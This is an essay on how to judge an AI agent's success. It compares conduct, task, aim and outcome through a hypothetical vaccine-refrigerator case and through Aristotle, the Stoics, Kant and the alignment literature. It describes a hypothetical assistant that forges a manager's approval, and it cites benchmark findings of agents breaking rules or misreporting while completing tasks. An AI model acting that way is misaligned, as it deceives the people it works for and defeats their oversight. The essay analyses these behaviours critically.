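# What counts as success for an AI system: dispositions, means and outcomes

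## What are we asking when we ask whether an AI system succeeded?

In the everyday sense, an artificial intelligence (AI) system succeeds when it does what somebody set it to do. That sense worked well enough for systems that played chess or labelled photographs, but it works less well for what developers call agents, which people trust with whole errands such as booking a flight or ordering supplies. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares how two leading companies define the word "agent". OpenAI's agents are "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's are systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. A system could therefore be an agent by Anthropic's definition without accomplishing any task, but not by OpenAI's.

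Somebody who calls an AI system successful may mean that it acted well, that it finished the job, or that the outcome was good. These usually go together, but they can differ when a well-disposed and capable system runs out of money, permission or time, or when a bad one gets lucky.

### The parts of an attempt

Any attempt by a person or a machine involves a disposition, a capability, some means and an outcome. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as a tendency to be honest or to pursue an assigned goal. A capability is what a system would reliably do if someone directed it at the task under suitable conditions. Means are whatever the system needs from outside itself to act, such as time, computing budget, tools, money, information and permissions. Influence, the power to change what other agents or institutions do, is an unusual means because a system that has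 it can often use it to get the others. The outcome is the resulting state of the world, whether or not anyone intended it.

In software, it is easy to confuse a system's capability with the means it has been given. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "efficacy" for an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it, which depends on both the agent and where it operates. A financial adviser that can only recommend trades differs greatly from one that can execute them, even if the same model runs both. The paper also describes "mediated" environments, in which a system affects the outside world only through people who read its output and decide what to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore argue that the profile of one underlying model can vary widely with its environment and its scaffold, the software around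 the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. So the claim that a model can buy a spare part is incomplete without details of which accounts it may use and who has to approve the purchase.

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests the model should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow. A success condition is the stated test for whether an attempt counts as a success, though principals seldom state one in full.

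### A refrigerator, a spare part and three assistants

Many vaccines must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C to remain potent, and the equipment that keeps them there often fails. *Root cause analysis underscores the importance of understanding* cites a joint World Health Organization and UNICEF statement, based on data from 55 low- and middle-income countries, that 14% of this equipment was out of order and another 41% was in poor working condition. Repairs are slow, often for reasons that have little to do with engineering. *Perspectives on the Performance of the Ethiopian Vaccine Supply Chain* reports that refrigerator repairs in Ethiopia have to wait for spare parts, technicians and administrative procedures. In Tana River County, Kenya, nearly 63% of the facilities covered by *Factors that influence the availability of childhood vaccine in healthcare facilities* reported that repairs take more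 than three weeks.

Suppose a clinic's refrigerator has broken down, and a cold box will protect the vaccines until Friday. On Monday the manager asks an AI assistant to get the spare part by Friday, and says nothing about payment.

System A identifies the right part, compares suppliers and finds one that can deliver on Thursday. It then discovers that it has no authority to pay. It reports this to the manager the same day, with the order ready for a signature, but nobody signs and the vaccines spoil.

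System B sends an order with the wrong part number to the first supplier it finds, and never notices that it cannot pay. A warehouse clerk mistakes the order for one a district hospital has already paid for and ships the hospital's part to the clinic, where it happens to fit.

System C meets the same obstacle as A. It forges an approval in the manager's name, and the part arrives on Thursday.

Researchers now stage the choice between A's course and C's. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated office tasks in which an agent cannot both reach the goal and follow a workplace rule, so it must either stop short and report or break the rule.

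### Four things that can succeed

Which of the three assistants succeeded depends on whether "success" refers to the system's conduct, the assigned task, the principal's wider aim or the state of the world. The assistants rank differently on each.

| Judged on | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's conduct | A | B | C |
| The assigned task | B and C (tied) | | A |
| The principal's wider aim | B | A | C |
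| The state of the world | C | A | B |

Conduct is how the system acted, given what it knew and what it had. A was careful and honest, B was careless, and C deceived the people it worked for. Ranking carelessness above forgery is a judgement about this case, and a sufficiently reckless B would reverse it. The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar division in his account of human agency, which, in GSDRC's summary, includes both direct control and effective power. Direct control is a person's ability to make choices and control procedures, whether or not they succeed, and effective power is the ability to achieve chosen results. A had direct control but lacked effective power. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, and the dispute over intent alignment is about whether people should ask more of a system than that it try in the right way.

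The ranking nearly reverses if we judge success by the assigned task. The manager asked for a part by Friday, and B and C delivered one but A did not.

The wider aim is what the manager wanted the part for. Askell and colleagues separate a principal's immediate desires, the specific outcome asked for, from the final goals behind the request and from "background desiderata", the unstated standards a response should meet. In their programming examples, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, and probably does not want it rewritten in another language. At the clinic, the final goal is a vaccination service that keeps running, and one background standard is that approvals are genuine. B served the wider aim best, though through no merit of its own. A lost a stock of vaccine, but the manager was left knowing exactly which permission was missing. C saved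 the stock, but the clinic can no longer rely on its own signatures. A manager who cared only about this month's doses would rank C above A, so the verdict depends heavily on how broadly the aim is defined.

The aim can also be achieved when the task fails. In *Vaccine wastage rates and attributed factors in rural and urban areas*, a study of two districts in Uganda, health workers described carrying vaccines to another facility when the power went off, and once moving the refrigerators to a police station. If A had proposed something similar on Monday, the clinic might have kept its vaccines, even though A would still not have got the part by Friday. A can fairly be faulted for not proposing it.

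That leaves the state of the world, which includes people outside the clinic. B's part belonged to a district hospital, and if the hospital holds more vaccine than the clinic, the lucky delivery caused more vaccine to spoil than it saved. Under A, the hospital received its part and only the clinic's stock spoiled. Under C, both stocks survived. This ranking depends on when we judge the outcome as well as whose outcomes we count. C looks best on Friday evening, but it might not after a year of forged approvals.

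### What counts as doing the task

Of these four, computer scientists have worked hardest to define the task. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) complained that researchers pick the tasks for training and evaluating AI systems case by case, with no theory of how one task relates to another. An aeronautical engineer knows how a change in wind speed affects an aircraft, but nobody had comparable knowledge of how moving from a board game to answering questions affects an AI system.

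Their proposal starts with a world, W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩, which consists of a set of variables V, the laws F by which they change, a starting state S₀, the domains D of values the variables may take, and any relations R that always hold between them. A state gives every variable a value, and a partial state gives values to some of them. A goal state is a partial state that the agent should reach, and a failure state is one that it should avoid. A problem consists of an initial state, goal states and failure states. A solution is a sequence of actions whose path through the possible states reaches all the goal states and none of the failure states. A task is a problem assigned to an agent, and the assignment includes how the agent learns of the problem, whether from a full description, hints or only rewards along the way. The agent has performed the task successfully "once the world's history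 contains a path that solved the problem".

By this definition, A failed because its history contains no such path. B succeeded, even though it was lucky, because its order set off the sequence that ended with a part at the clinic. The case would be less clear if a neighbouring clinic had dropped off a spare without anyone asking. The world would then have reached the goal state, but not through any action of B's, and the definition of a solution requires actions.

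C is the hard case. It failed if a forged approval is among the failure states, but succeeded if the manager specified only the part and the deadline. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) gives a later definition that better accommodates the manager's unspoken expectations. It defines performing a task as achieving a goal in a given environment according to performance criteria, while possibly meeting additional requirements, and these requirements confine the system to a subset of feasible states. On that account, C did not perform the task at all, provided that someone has defined the feasible set to exclude forgery. Defining that set is the difficult part, and it is part of the wider problem of specifying success, in benchmarks as much as in clinics.

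Thórisson and colleagues deliberately left honesty, effort and skill out of their 2016 definition. They included the agent's body in the theory but not its "mind", so that researchers would stop confusing the properties of a learner with those of its task. Their definition answers only one of the four questions about the refrigerator.

Thórisson and colleagues do address means. Real tasks take time and energy, and often money, materials or labour, and they argue that a task model that omits these in effect assumes they are infinite. Their example is a car on a frictionless surface that must pass a target position before a deadline with some energy left. It starts with 10 joules. At full power it uses up its energy in one second and arrives after 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 joules per second it arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left. The deadline and the energy budget are part of the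 task, so they determine which of these drives succeeds.

The clinic's manager did not take money into account, and A's failure looks different once we do. The only way A could have planned to get the part required a forged approval. If forgery counts as a failure state, then A did not fail at a feasible task, because the only other solution was the kind of accident that happened to B.

### What hangs on the verdict

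Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it depends on judging whether a system has succeeded. Training is the clearest example. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A grader that checks only whether the part arrived will reward B and C and give A nothing. The damage may also extend beyond purchasing. Askell and colleagues report Anthropic's current understanding that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. This is a developer's account of its own experience, and the document offers no experiment to support it, but if it is right, rewarding a system for one forgery affects its view of itself as well as how it buys parts. Rewarding conduct alone is also risky, because an assistant that earns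 full marks for a well-written report of failure has little reason to look for the police station. Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

Organisations also use such verdicts to decide what to deploy. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents serving simulated retail and airline customers, then examined how each reported success came about. They call a success corrupt if the agent reached the correct end state but broke a rule, misreported something or disregarded the customer on the way. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. On the ordinary score, GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts. Once Cao and colleagues excluded the corrupt runs, no model managed more than 24%. Many of these violations are milder than C's, such as misquoting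 a policy, and GPT-5 acted as judge, including of its own runs, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But a company that looked only at the ordinary score could not have told C from an honest assistant.

People base their trust on outcomes even when they think they should not. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a classic 1988 experiment, this time with 692 participants. All read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded, others that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a physician's decision to operate at an average of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the odds were the same. Even those who said outcomes should not count rated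 the decision higher after a success, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. These were human decisions about surgery, and people may judge software differently. But the participants knew the odds. A clinic manager who sees only a working refrigerator knows less than they did, and will be strongly tempted to trust B more than A.

Ignoring the means available to an AI system distorts a verdict most when the verdict assigns blame. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list liability for what AI agents do among the open questions in governance. Medicine has faced a version of this question for decades. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian proposed judging care by structure, process and outcome, a scheme that *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* applies to hospital wards. Structure covers the resources and policies behind the care, process covers what providers do for the patient,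 and outcome is the end state, so the three correspond fairly closely to means, conduct and outcome. In a 1988 passage that Healthcare Economist quotes, Donabedian wrote that outcomes have the advantage of reflecting every contribution to care, including the patient's. He also considered this a handicap, because someone has to examine the process that led to an outcome to learn what went wrong. A manager who finds spoiled vaccines on Saturday and does not read A's report will probably replace the assistant with another that also lacks the authority to pay.

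## Can a good agent that lacks the means to act be said to succeed?

A manager who replaces an honest AI assistant because it had no authority to make payments treats its lack of means as a fault. Philosophers have disagreed since ancient Greece about whether such judgements are unfair. Their examples were people, such as a generous man with no money or a doctor whose patient dies despite faultless treatment.

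They disagree partly because they are judging different things. One can judge whether an agent is good, whether it acted well, or whether its life or project went well. Suppose a generous man loses his money before he can found the school he has planned. He may be as generous as ever and do the best he can with what remains, but he never founds the school. The main philosophical views differ over which of these judgments bad luck can change.

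### Virtue and its equipment

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the best human life consists in. He calls it *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", though it means a life that goes well more than a pleasant mood. He thinks virtue, the settled excellence of a person's character, is not enough for happiness, because a man could have it and sleep all his life, or suffer the greatest disasters, and nobody would call him happy "except for argument's sake". So he concludes that happiness must be the exercise of virtue. He compares this to the Olympic games, where only people who compete can win the crown, even if someone stronger is watching.

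Acting requires equipment in a way that having a trait does not. Aristotle says noble action is difficult, and may even be impossible, "without some furniture of fortune". He counts friends, wealth and political influence as instruments that many actions require. He puts good birth, children and good looks in a separate group, since they are not tools but a life without them is less happy. An agent that lacks the means to act is short of the instruments.

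Aristotle returns to the instruments of virtuous action near the end of the Nicomachean Ethics. The generous need money to give, the just need it to pay what they owe, the brave need strength, and the temperate need the freedom to indulge, since otherwise they have nothing to resist. His reasons are partly practical, because nobody can give away money he does not have, and partly about evidence, because "a mere wish cannot be tested" and unjust people also pretend that they wish to act justly. If a generous man has no means, his neighbours cannot tell him from a man who only likes to think himself generous.

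Aristotle then considers the dispute over whether purpose or action matters more to virtue. He answers that complete virtue requires both, and that greater and nobler actions require more means. On this account, a generous man without money has incomplete virtue, though he is not a worse man for lacking money.

It is less clear whether he has acted well. *Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein 2014) mentions a reading by Jennifer Whiting on which a virtuous action includes the result it aims at, such as the benefit to a friend. On this reading, a person who tried to help and failed did not quite perform the virtuous action. But Klein also cites a passage from Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* in which praise and blame depend on the agent's decision, even though a successful virtuous act is more worth choosing than a virtuous intention alone.

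Two other remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* soften the demand for means. The first is that a moderate supply is enough, since private citizens seem to do what is right no less than princes, and perhaps more. The second is that a good man makes the best of his circumstances, as a good general makes the best use of the forces he has and a good shoemaker makes the best shoe that the leather allows. If he meets the fate of Priam, the king of Troy who lost his sons and his city in old age, he will not be truly happy, but he will not become miserable either, because he will never do anything hateful.

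In Aristotle's shoemaker example, the standard of conduct depends on the agent's means, but a shoe made from poor leather is still not a good shoe. The standard applies only if the shoemaker has some leather. Without any, he is close to the virtuous man asleep, whose life Aristotle has already refused to call happy.

### An archer who need not hit the target

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that fortune could not change any of the three verdicts. They held that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness. One of the best surviving accounts of their view is Cicero's *De Finibus*, a set of dialogues in which the Roman statesman Cato speaks for the school. The Greek lawgiver Solon had warned that nobody should be called happy until his life is over. Aristotle took the warning seriously and included a full lifetime in his definition of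 happiness. Cato calls the warning unwise, because a wise man's happiness does not depend on what happens later.

He gives the example of a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The man's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired" in the 1931 Loeb translation, and "to be selected but not sought" in the version in Sellars's *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*. The target determines where the archer points the arrow, but he succeeds by achieving his end, which he has done by the time the arrow leaves the string. If a gust of wind then blows the arrow off course, he misses the target but has still achieved his end.

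Most things that people want are like the target. The Stoics called health, wealth and freedom from pain "indifferent", meaning that they make no difference to happiness. But most Stoics still ranked some indifferent things above others. Aristo, an early member of the school, rejected any such ranking, and the others objected that this would throw life into confusion, since wisdom would have nothing to choose between. Zeno therefore called some indifferent things "preferred" and their opposites "rejected". He took the term "preferred" from royal courts, where people spoke of promoting the officials just below the king but never the king himself. Health is like one of those officials, and no amount of it adds up to a good. A wise person selects health over illness whenever circumstances allow, but is no less happy if illness comes.

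Cicero's Stoic judges actions in the same way. He says that some offences, such as robbing a temple, depend on their results, but fear, grief and lust are faults as soon as they begin, even if nothing comes of them. We should likewise judge virtuous actions from the start, he says, and "not in their successful completion".

The archer has a bow, but some Stoics seem to have thought that an agent could act without any such means. Klein cites Seneca's report that two heads of the school, Cleanthes and Chrysippus, disagreed about what walking is. Cleanthes said it was breath extending from the mind's commanding faculty to the feet, and Chrysippus said it was the commanding faculty itself. If Chrysippus was right, a man who resolves to walk and then finds his legs tied has already done everything that counts as his action.

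According to Klein's later paper, *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents*, the Stoics still thought that a virtuous agent needs some indifferent things to work with, as an artist needs canvas and paint. But any circumstances will do, poverty as well as wealth. This is the sharpest difference from Aristotle, who thinks that better equipment makes greater actions possible.

### Why aim at what does not matter?

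Ancient critics found it odd to aim so carefully at something when getting it makes no difference. In the fourth book of *De Finibus*, Cicero asks his listeners not to laugh at a man who says there is no difference between certain things and then tells people to choose some and reject others. Plutarch, in a line that Klein quotes, asked what could be rational about selecting things that have no use or value.

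Klein traces a more exact form of the objection to Carneades, a sceptic of the second century BC. It leaves the Stoics with two possible conclusions, neither of which they could accept. If health and wealth are worth pursuing because they contribute to virtue or happiness, then they are goods, and happiness depends partly on fortune after all. If they are worth pursuing for some reason unconnected with happiness, then people have two ultimate ends, although the Stoics agreed with their rivals that happiness is the single end of all rational action.

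Carneades supported this by arguing that no skill is concerned only with itself. Medicine is concerned with health, and navigation with steering a ship. Greek writers called such skills "stochastic", from a word for aiming, because perfect practice does not guarantee the result and the result can come about without any skill. Carneades's example of a result without skill was a likeness of the god Pan that appeared by chance in the stone quarries of Chios. Aristotle had already distinguished the function of a stochastic skill from its end, as Klein explains. A doctor's function is to do everything possible for the patient, even one who cannot recover, but the end of medicine is still health. If health had no value, there would be little reason to practise medicine. So if virtue is a skill of this kind, whatever it aims at must be worth having.

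Many modern scholars think that the Stoics regarded virtue as a stochastic skill, and they cite Cicero's archer as evidence. Sellars, for example, reads the passage as treating archery as an art in which expertise does not guarantee success. Klein argues that this reading gives the Stoics their opponent's theory. Ordinary archers want to hit the target, but Cicero's archer proposes only to aim well, and Klein thinks that the Stoics introduced him to show how virtue differs from archery. The Latin is uncertain, and Klein follows editors who bracket a confusing phrase, so the archer alone cannot settle the matter. But soon afterwards the Stoic speaker says outright that wisdom is like acting or dancing, where the end is the performance itself, and not like seamanship or medicine.

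Games fit the Stoic view even better, because they have targets. Klein draws on Thomas Hurka, who argues that a game is valuable because of how people play it, even though its goal is trivial. Nobody has much reason to care whether a small plastic ball is in a hole in the ground, but putting it there in one stroke from 220 yards may be a fine thing to do. The Stoic teacher Epictetus described Socrates at his trial as a man playing ball well, where the ball was prison, exile, poison and the prospect of leaving his children orphans. A good player takes great care over how he plays but attaches no importance to the ball itself.

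This reading answers the charge that the Stoic position is incoherent, because a golfer can, without contradiction, try as hard as possible to sink a putt and believe that only the playing matters. It does less to explain why people should aim at health in particular, since health is not a target set by the rules of a game. Klein offers an answer in a later paper, which he calls a rational reconstruction because the ancient texts do not state it in full. The fact that something is preferred gives a person a reason to believe that pursuing it is appropriate, since nature usually allots such things to living creatures, but it is not a separate reason to want the thing. This avoids Carneades's dilemma only for someone who believes, as the Stoics did, that nature follows a rational plan.

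The reading also shows why the Stoic view is hard to accept. Klein accepts that, on this view, a doctor who desires to cure her patient has a false belief about what is good. Her art requires her to do everything in her power to cure him, but if she has done so, she has nothing to regret when he dies. Klein notes that for Aristotle the doctor's desire is rational even though the cure is not hers to decide, and most patients would probably agree with him. The comparison between games and medicine is weakest here, because a patient, unlike a ball, has a stake in the outcome.

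### A good will that achieves nothing

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant also makes an agent's worth independent of results, but he does not claim that results do not matter to happiness. He first claims that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage, wealth and power can all do harm when the will that uses them is bad, and a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. A good will is good because of how it wills, whatever it brings about. Kant imagines a will that misfortune, or the "niggardly provision of a step-motherly nature", has left powerless to carry out its purpose. If it made its greatest efforts and still achieved nothing, he says, it would shine by its own light, like a jewel. Its usefulness would be only the setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle and attracts people who are not yet good judges of jewels.

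Kant adds in brackets that a good will must involve "the summoning of all means in our power", not just a wish. A rich man who hopes his hungry neighbours will find food but does nothing to help does not meet this condition, however warm his feelings.

How much Kant demands therefore depends on what the agent has. A poor man may have only an afternoon's work to give his neighbours, while a rich man who gives only an afternoon has left most of his means unused. Kant limits the duty to help in the same way, since he says it is a duty to be beneficent "when we can".

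"All means" does not include dishonest ones. In the same part of the work, Kant asks whether a person in distress may make a promise that he does not intend to keep. He answers no, because the person could not will that everybody did the same. If everybody did, nobody would believe promises, and making one would be pointless. So a man who could fund his school only by deceiving a lender does not fall short of the condition by refusing.

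How hard an agent must look for means is less clear. Somebody who gives up after the first refusal has hardly summoned everything in his power, but the search could go on indefinitely, and Kant gives no rule for when it may stop. Observers also have difficulty telling whether an agent has met the condition. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because his business depends on it, and who therefore acts just as a shopkeeper who is honest from duty would. Aristotle thought that others could tell whether a man was generous once he had money, but for Kant even a gift leaves the giver's motive in doubt. Failed efforts leave some evidence, such as letters to lenders or offers of work, so a real attempt is easier to tell from an idle wish than Kant's image of the jewel might suggest.

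Kant's image of the good will as a jewel resembles the Stoic account of virtue, as Klein observes. But Kant defines happiness as general well-being and contentment with one's condition, and says that a good will makes a person worthy of happiness without guaranteeing it. He can therefore say that the man who never founded his school failed in his project, though his will kept its full worth. A Stoic would have to add that nothing good has been lost, which is harder to believe when the children still have no school.

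### Luck in results and in circumstances

In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called "Moral Luck", in which they questioned whether moral standing is as immune to luck as Kant believed. Nagel starts from Kant's comparison of a good will to a jewel. He finds the principle behind it convincing, which is that people deserve moral judgement only for what they control, but he shows that ordinary judgement often breaks it.

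Williams's main example of luck in results is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live on a Pacific island, where he hopes to become a great artist. Williams argues that whether the painter was justified in going depends on whether he succeeds, which he cannot know when he leaves. But the kind of failure matters. If he turns out to have no gift, the project itself was mistaken. If he suffers an injury on the voyage and can never paint again, the project comes to nothing, but nobody will ever find out whether he was wrong to try. A lack of means is usually more like the injury than the missing talent, because it stops a project without showing whether the project was any good. Williams adds that even if the painter succeeds, he may be unable to justify himself to the family he left.

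Nagel's example of luck in circumstances is a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. An actual camp officer might likewise have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. People condemn the officer and not the emigrant, although neither controlled the events that separated their lives. Lack of money keeps the generous man from doing good, much as leaving Germany may have kept the emigrant from doing harm.

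The main reply is that luck affects what we know about an agent but not the agent's worth. Norvin Richards defended a version of it in "Luck and Desert" (1986). In another of Nagel's examples, a driver who has neglected his brakes kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver may be just as careless, but no child runs in front of him. According to the reply, the accident reveals a fault that both drivers share, and they deserve the same blame even though only one is likely to receive it. Aristotle's remark that a mere wish cannot be tested fits this reply, since he treats money partly as a way to find out who is generous.

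This explains many cases but does not fully describe how people judge. In the heart operation experiment, participants rated the physician's decision lower when the patient died, even though the death gave them no new information about the decision. A defender of the reply can say that the participants were mistaken.

Luck in circumstances is a harder case for the reply, which works only if there is a fact about what the emigrant would have done in Germany. The reply also seems to imply that he may deserve blame for crimes he never committed. By the same reasoning, the generous man deserves credit for gifts he never made. That seems right if his bank fails the day after he signs the cheque, but less right if he has been poor all his life and has only imagined what he would do with a fortune. Kant's condition helps to explain the difference, because in the first case the man has already summoned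 the means he had.

### Which verdicts depend on means

The table shows whether each verdict depends on the means or luck that an agent happens to have.

| View | The agent is good | It acted well | Its life or project went well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | In part: virtue can exist unused but needs deeds to be complete | In part: a good agent makes the best of what it has, but many actions need instruments | Yes |
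| The Stoics | No | No | No |
| Kant | No | No, if it used every honest means it had | Yes |
| Williams and Nagel | Yes, as people ordinarily judge | Yes, as people ordinarily judge | Yes |
| The reply to them | No, though the evidence does | No, though the evidence does | Yes |

Only the Stoics deny that means affect how well a life or project goes, because they hold that a successful life consists entirely of virtue. On the other views, the school that was never founded is a failed project, but these views differ on how far its would-be founder has also failed.

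None of these philosophers was writing about software, and the first two assistants in the refrigerator case may have no will or happiness of their own. The philosophers' views apply to an AI system only as views about its disposition, conduct and task.

For Aristotle, A did well with what it had but left its work incomplete, while B's delivery was good luck and no sign of excellence. For the Stoics, A attained its end by doing all it could, and B missed its end although the part arrived. For Kant, A loses no worth because the vaccines spoiled, provided it tried every honest means it had, and B gains none because the refrigerator works. Williams and Nagel would expect people to think better of B and worse of A because of what happened, and would doubt that anyone can set such judgements aside completely. The reply to them is that A deserves more credit than B whatever happened to the vaccines,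 and that luck only kept the manager from noticing B's carelessness.

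## Is it enough that an AI system tries to do what people want?

Some AI researchers also judge a system by what it is trying to do rather than what it achieves. The best-known version of this view is from Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he called this property "intent alignment", which distinguishes it from broader uses of "alignment".

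Christiano's model of an aligned AI is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or notice the side effect without realising that H would mind. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, and teaching them more about H would make them better at the job without making them more aligned, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability.

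In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de re* reading, the claim is about the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and it is false because A is not trying to buy oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, the claim is that A aims to do whatever H wants, which is true even though A is mistaken about which fruit H prefers. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned.

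Someone who sees only the bag of apples cannot tell A from an assistant that simply likes buying apples. If H asks for oranges, only A will switch. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what H wants. Christiano says it should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It may misjudge whether to ask, too, and still be aligned.

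Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. Developers can't simply infer a system's motives from the objective they trained it on. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that doesn't mean people are motivated to maximise it. He finds "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying", and treats clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

### Definitions that include the result

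Other researchers, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have used "alignment" for the whole problem of building advanced AI that produces good outcomes. The corresponding property is usually called outcome alignment, which a system has if it actually brings about what its principal wants.

What a principal wants may be the thing requested or the goal behind the request, so there are four options. In the refrigerator case they look like this:

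| | What the manager asked for | The manager's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| The system intends it | It tries to get the part by Friday | It tries to keep the vaccination service running |
| The system achieves it | It gets the part by Friday | It keeps the vaccination service running |

Intent alignment belongs in the top row, usually on the left, although "what H wants it to do" is broader than the literal instruction. Outcome alignment belongs in the bottom row. Researchers disagree about whether the term should cover the left-hand cell, the right-hand cell or both.

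Choosing between the columns raises its own problems. *Attunement not alignment*, an essay from September 2026, objects that no group of people is trustworthy enough to have its intentions built into a superintelligent system. It adds that even one person's intentions may contradict what that person would want after more thought. These are good reasons to doubt that a very powerful system should simply follow instructions. But they concern what the system should aim at, and a system can aim at someone's true goals and still fail to achieve them.

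Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, draws the line differently in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An agent is impact-aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. His version of intent alignment depends on the agent's "behavioural objective", which is whatever the agent appears to be optimising for. The agent is intent-aligned if the best possible policy for pursuing that objective would be impact-aligned. In other words, we imagine the agent pursuing the same objective without making any mistakes, and ask whether it would do anything bad. He then adds capability robustness, which means that the agent pursues its objective well even in conditions unlike those of its training. The three are related as follows, where ∧ means "and":

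intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → impact alignment

The implication holds in only one direction, because an agent can avoid bad actions without having good aims, for instance if it is too weak to do harm. A reviewer of the post also found it unclear what pursuing an objective "well" requires, and gave the example of a researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI system. Since the researcher meant no harm, the formula implies that the researcher lacked capability robustness, but the reviewer could not say in what sense.

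Impact alignment is a weaker requirement than outcome alignment because it forbids bad actions without requiring good results, so a system that never does anything satisfies it. If we replace impact alignment with outcome alignment on the right of the arrow, the formula fails. A is a counterexample, because it was trying to do what the manager wanted and was capable of ordering the part, but had no authority to pay. Good intentions and capability guarantee the outcome only if the system also has the means to achieve it.

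### Does competence belong inside alignment?

Christiano preferred the narrow definition partly because he thought the broader ones included less urgent problems that need different techniques. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, built on this to argue for splitting the task of building useful AI into motivation and competence. The usual approach had been to define the behaviour people want and then optimise a system to produce it. Shah worried that under strong optimisation even a slightly wrong definition could lead to very bad outcomes. He argued that a well-meaning but slightly incompetent system will probably make small mistakes and is much less likely to cause human extinction. He also pointed out that people already manage the motivation part. It is easy to imagine one person sincerely trying to help another, even though it is hard to imagine anyone who could state the other's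 goals exactly and pursue them perfectly.

What AI systems are trying to do matters more as they take over more work. In the interview with Filan, Christiano accepts a comparison with a bad employee but supposes that there are ten bad employees for every human. If those systems did almost all the work and were trying to do something other than what people want, people would struggle to take the work back, and making the systems more competent would make this harder.

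*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence, and shows that preventing one can conflict with preventing the other. For example, somebody worried about misinformation will welcome research that stops language models from inventing facts, but somebody worried about an AI takeover may object because the same research could make a misaligned model better at scheming against its overseers. If "alignment" covers both concerns, the same research can count as both progress and a setback.

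Wei Dai objected that Shah's division moved urgent problems into "competence", where people would take them less seriously. He worried that well-meaning AI systems might corrupt human values by accident. They might give people power faster than people's moral development could keep up, invent pleasures much harder to resist than video games, or produce persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments. Dai considered the danger from such systems comparable to that from badly motivated ones.

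Shah replied that a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that actually helping is much harder than realising this, and that a system cannot tell which changes are irreversible in a way that matters until it knows a lot about what people value. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation, since that probably takes a very competent system.

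Christiano accepted that a definition should not settle research priorities. He still wanted a separate name for each problem, and guessed that work on motivation did roughly ten times as much good as work on how values change. The remaining disagreement is about the size of two risks, which a definition cannot resolve.

Christiano's better argument against the broad definition is that it has no obvious boundary. A system that predicts the world more accurately will usually get better outcomes, so outcome alignment could include most of AI research. Defenders of the definition can answer that research contributes to alignment if it leads to more desirable outcomes among those that are equally hard to achieve, and to capability if it makes harder outcomes achievable. Giving a system more means also counts as adding capability. If the clinic gave its assistant a payment account, the assistant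 could achieve more but would be no better aligned.

Many recent authors nevertheless treat competence as part of alignment. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) lists competence as the first of three dimensions and defines it as the knowledge, skills or behaviour a model needs for its intended purpose. Under task reliability, one of the concepts that Jha and colleagues describe, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs are less competent than the best possible. By that standard, A would be slightly misaligned, because it never suggested storing the vaccines somewhere else.

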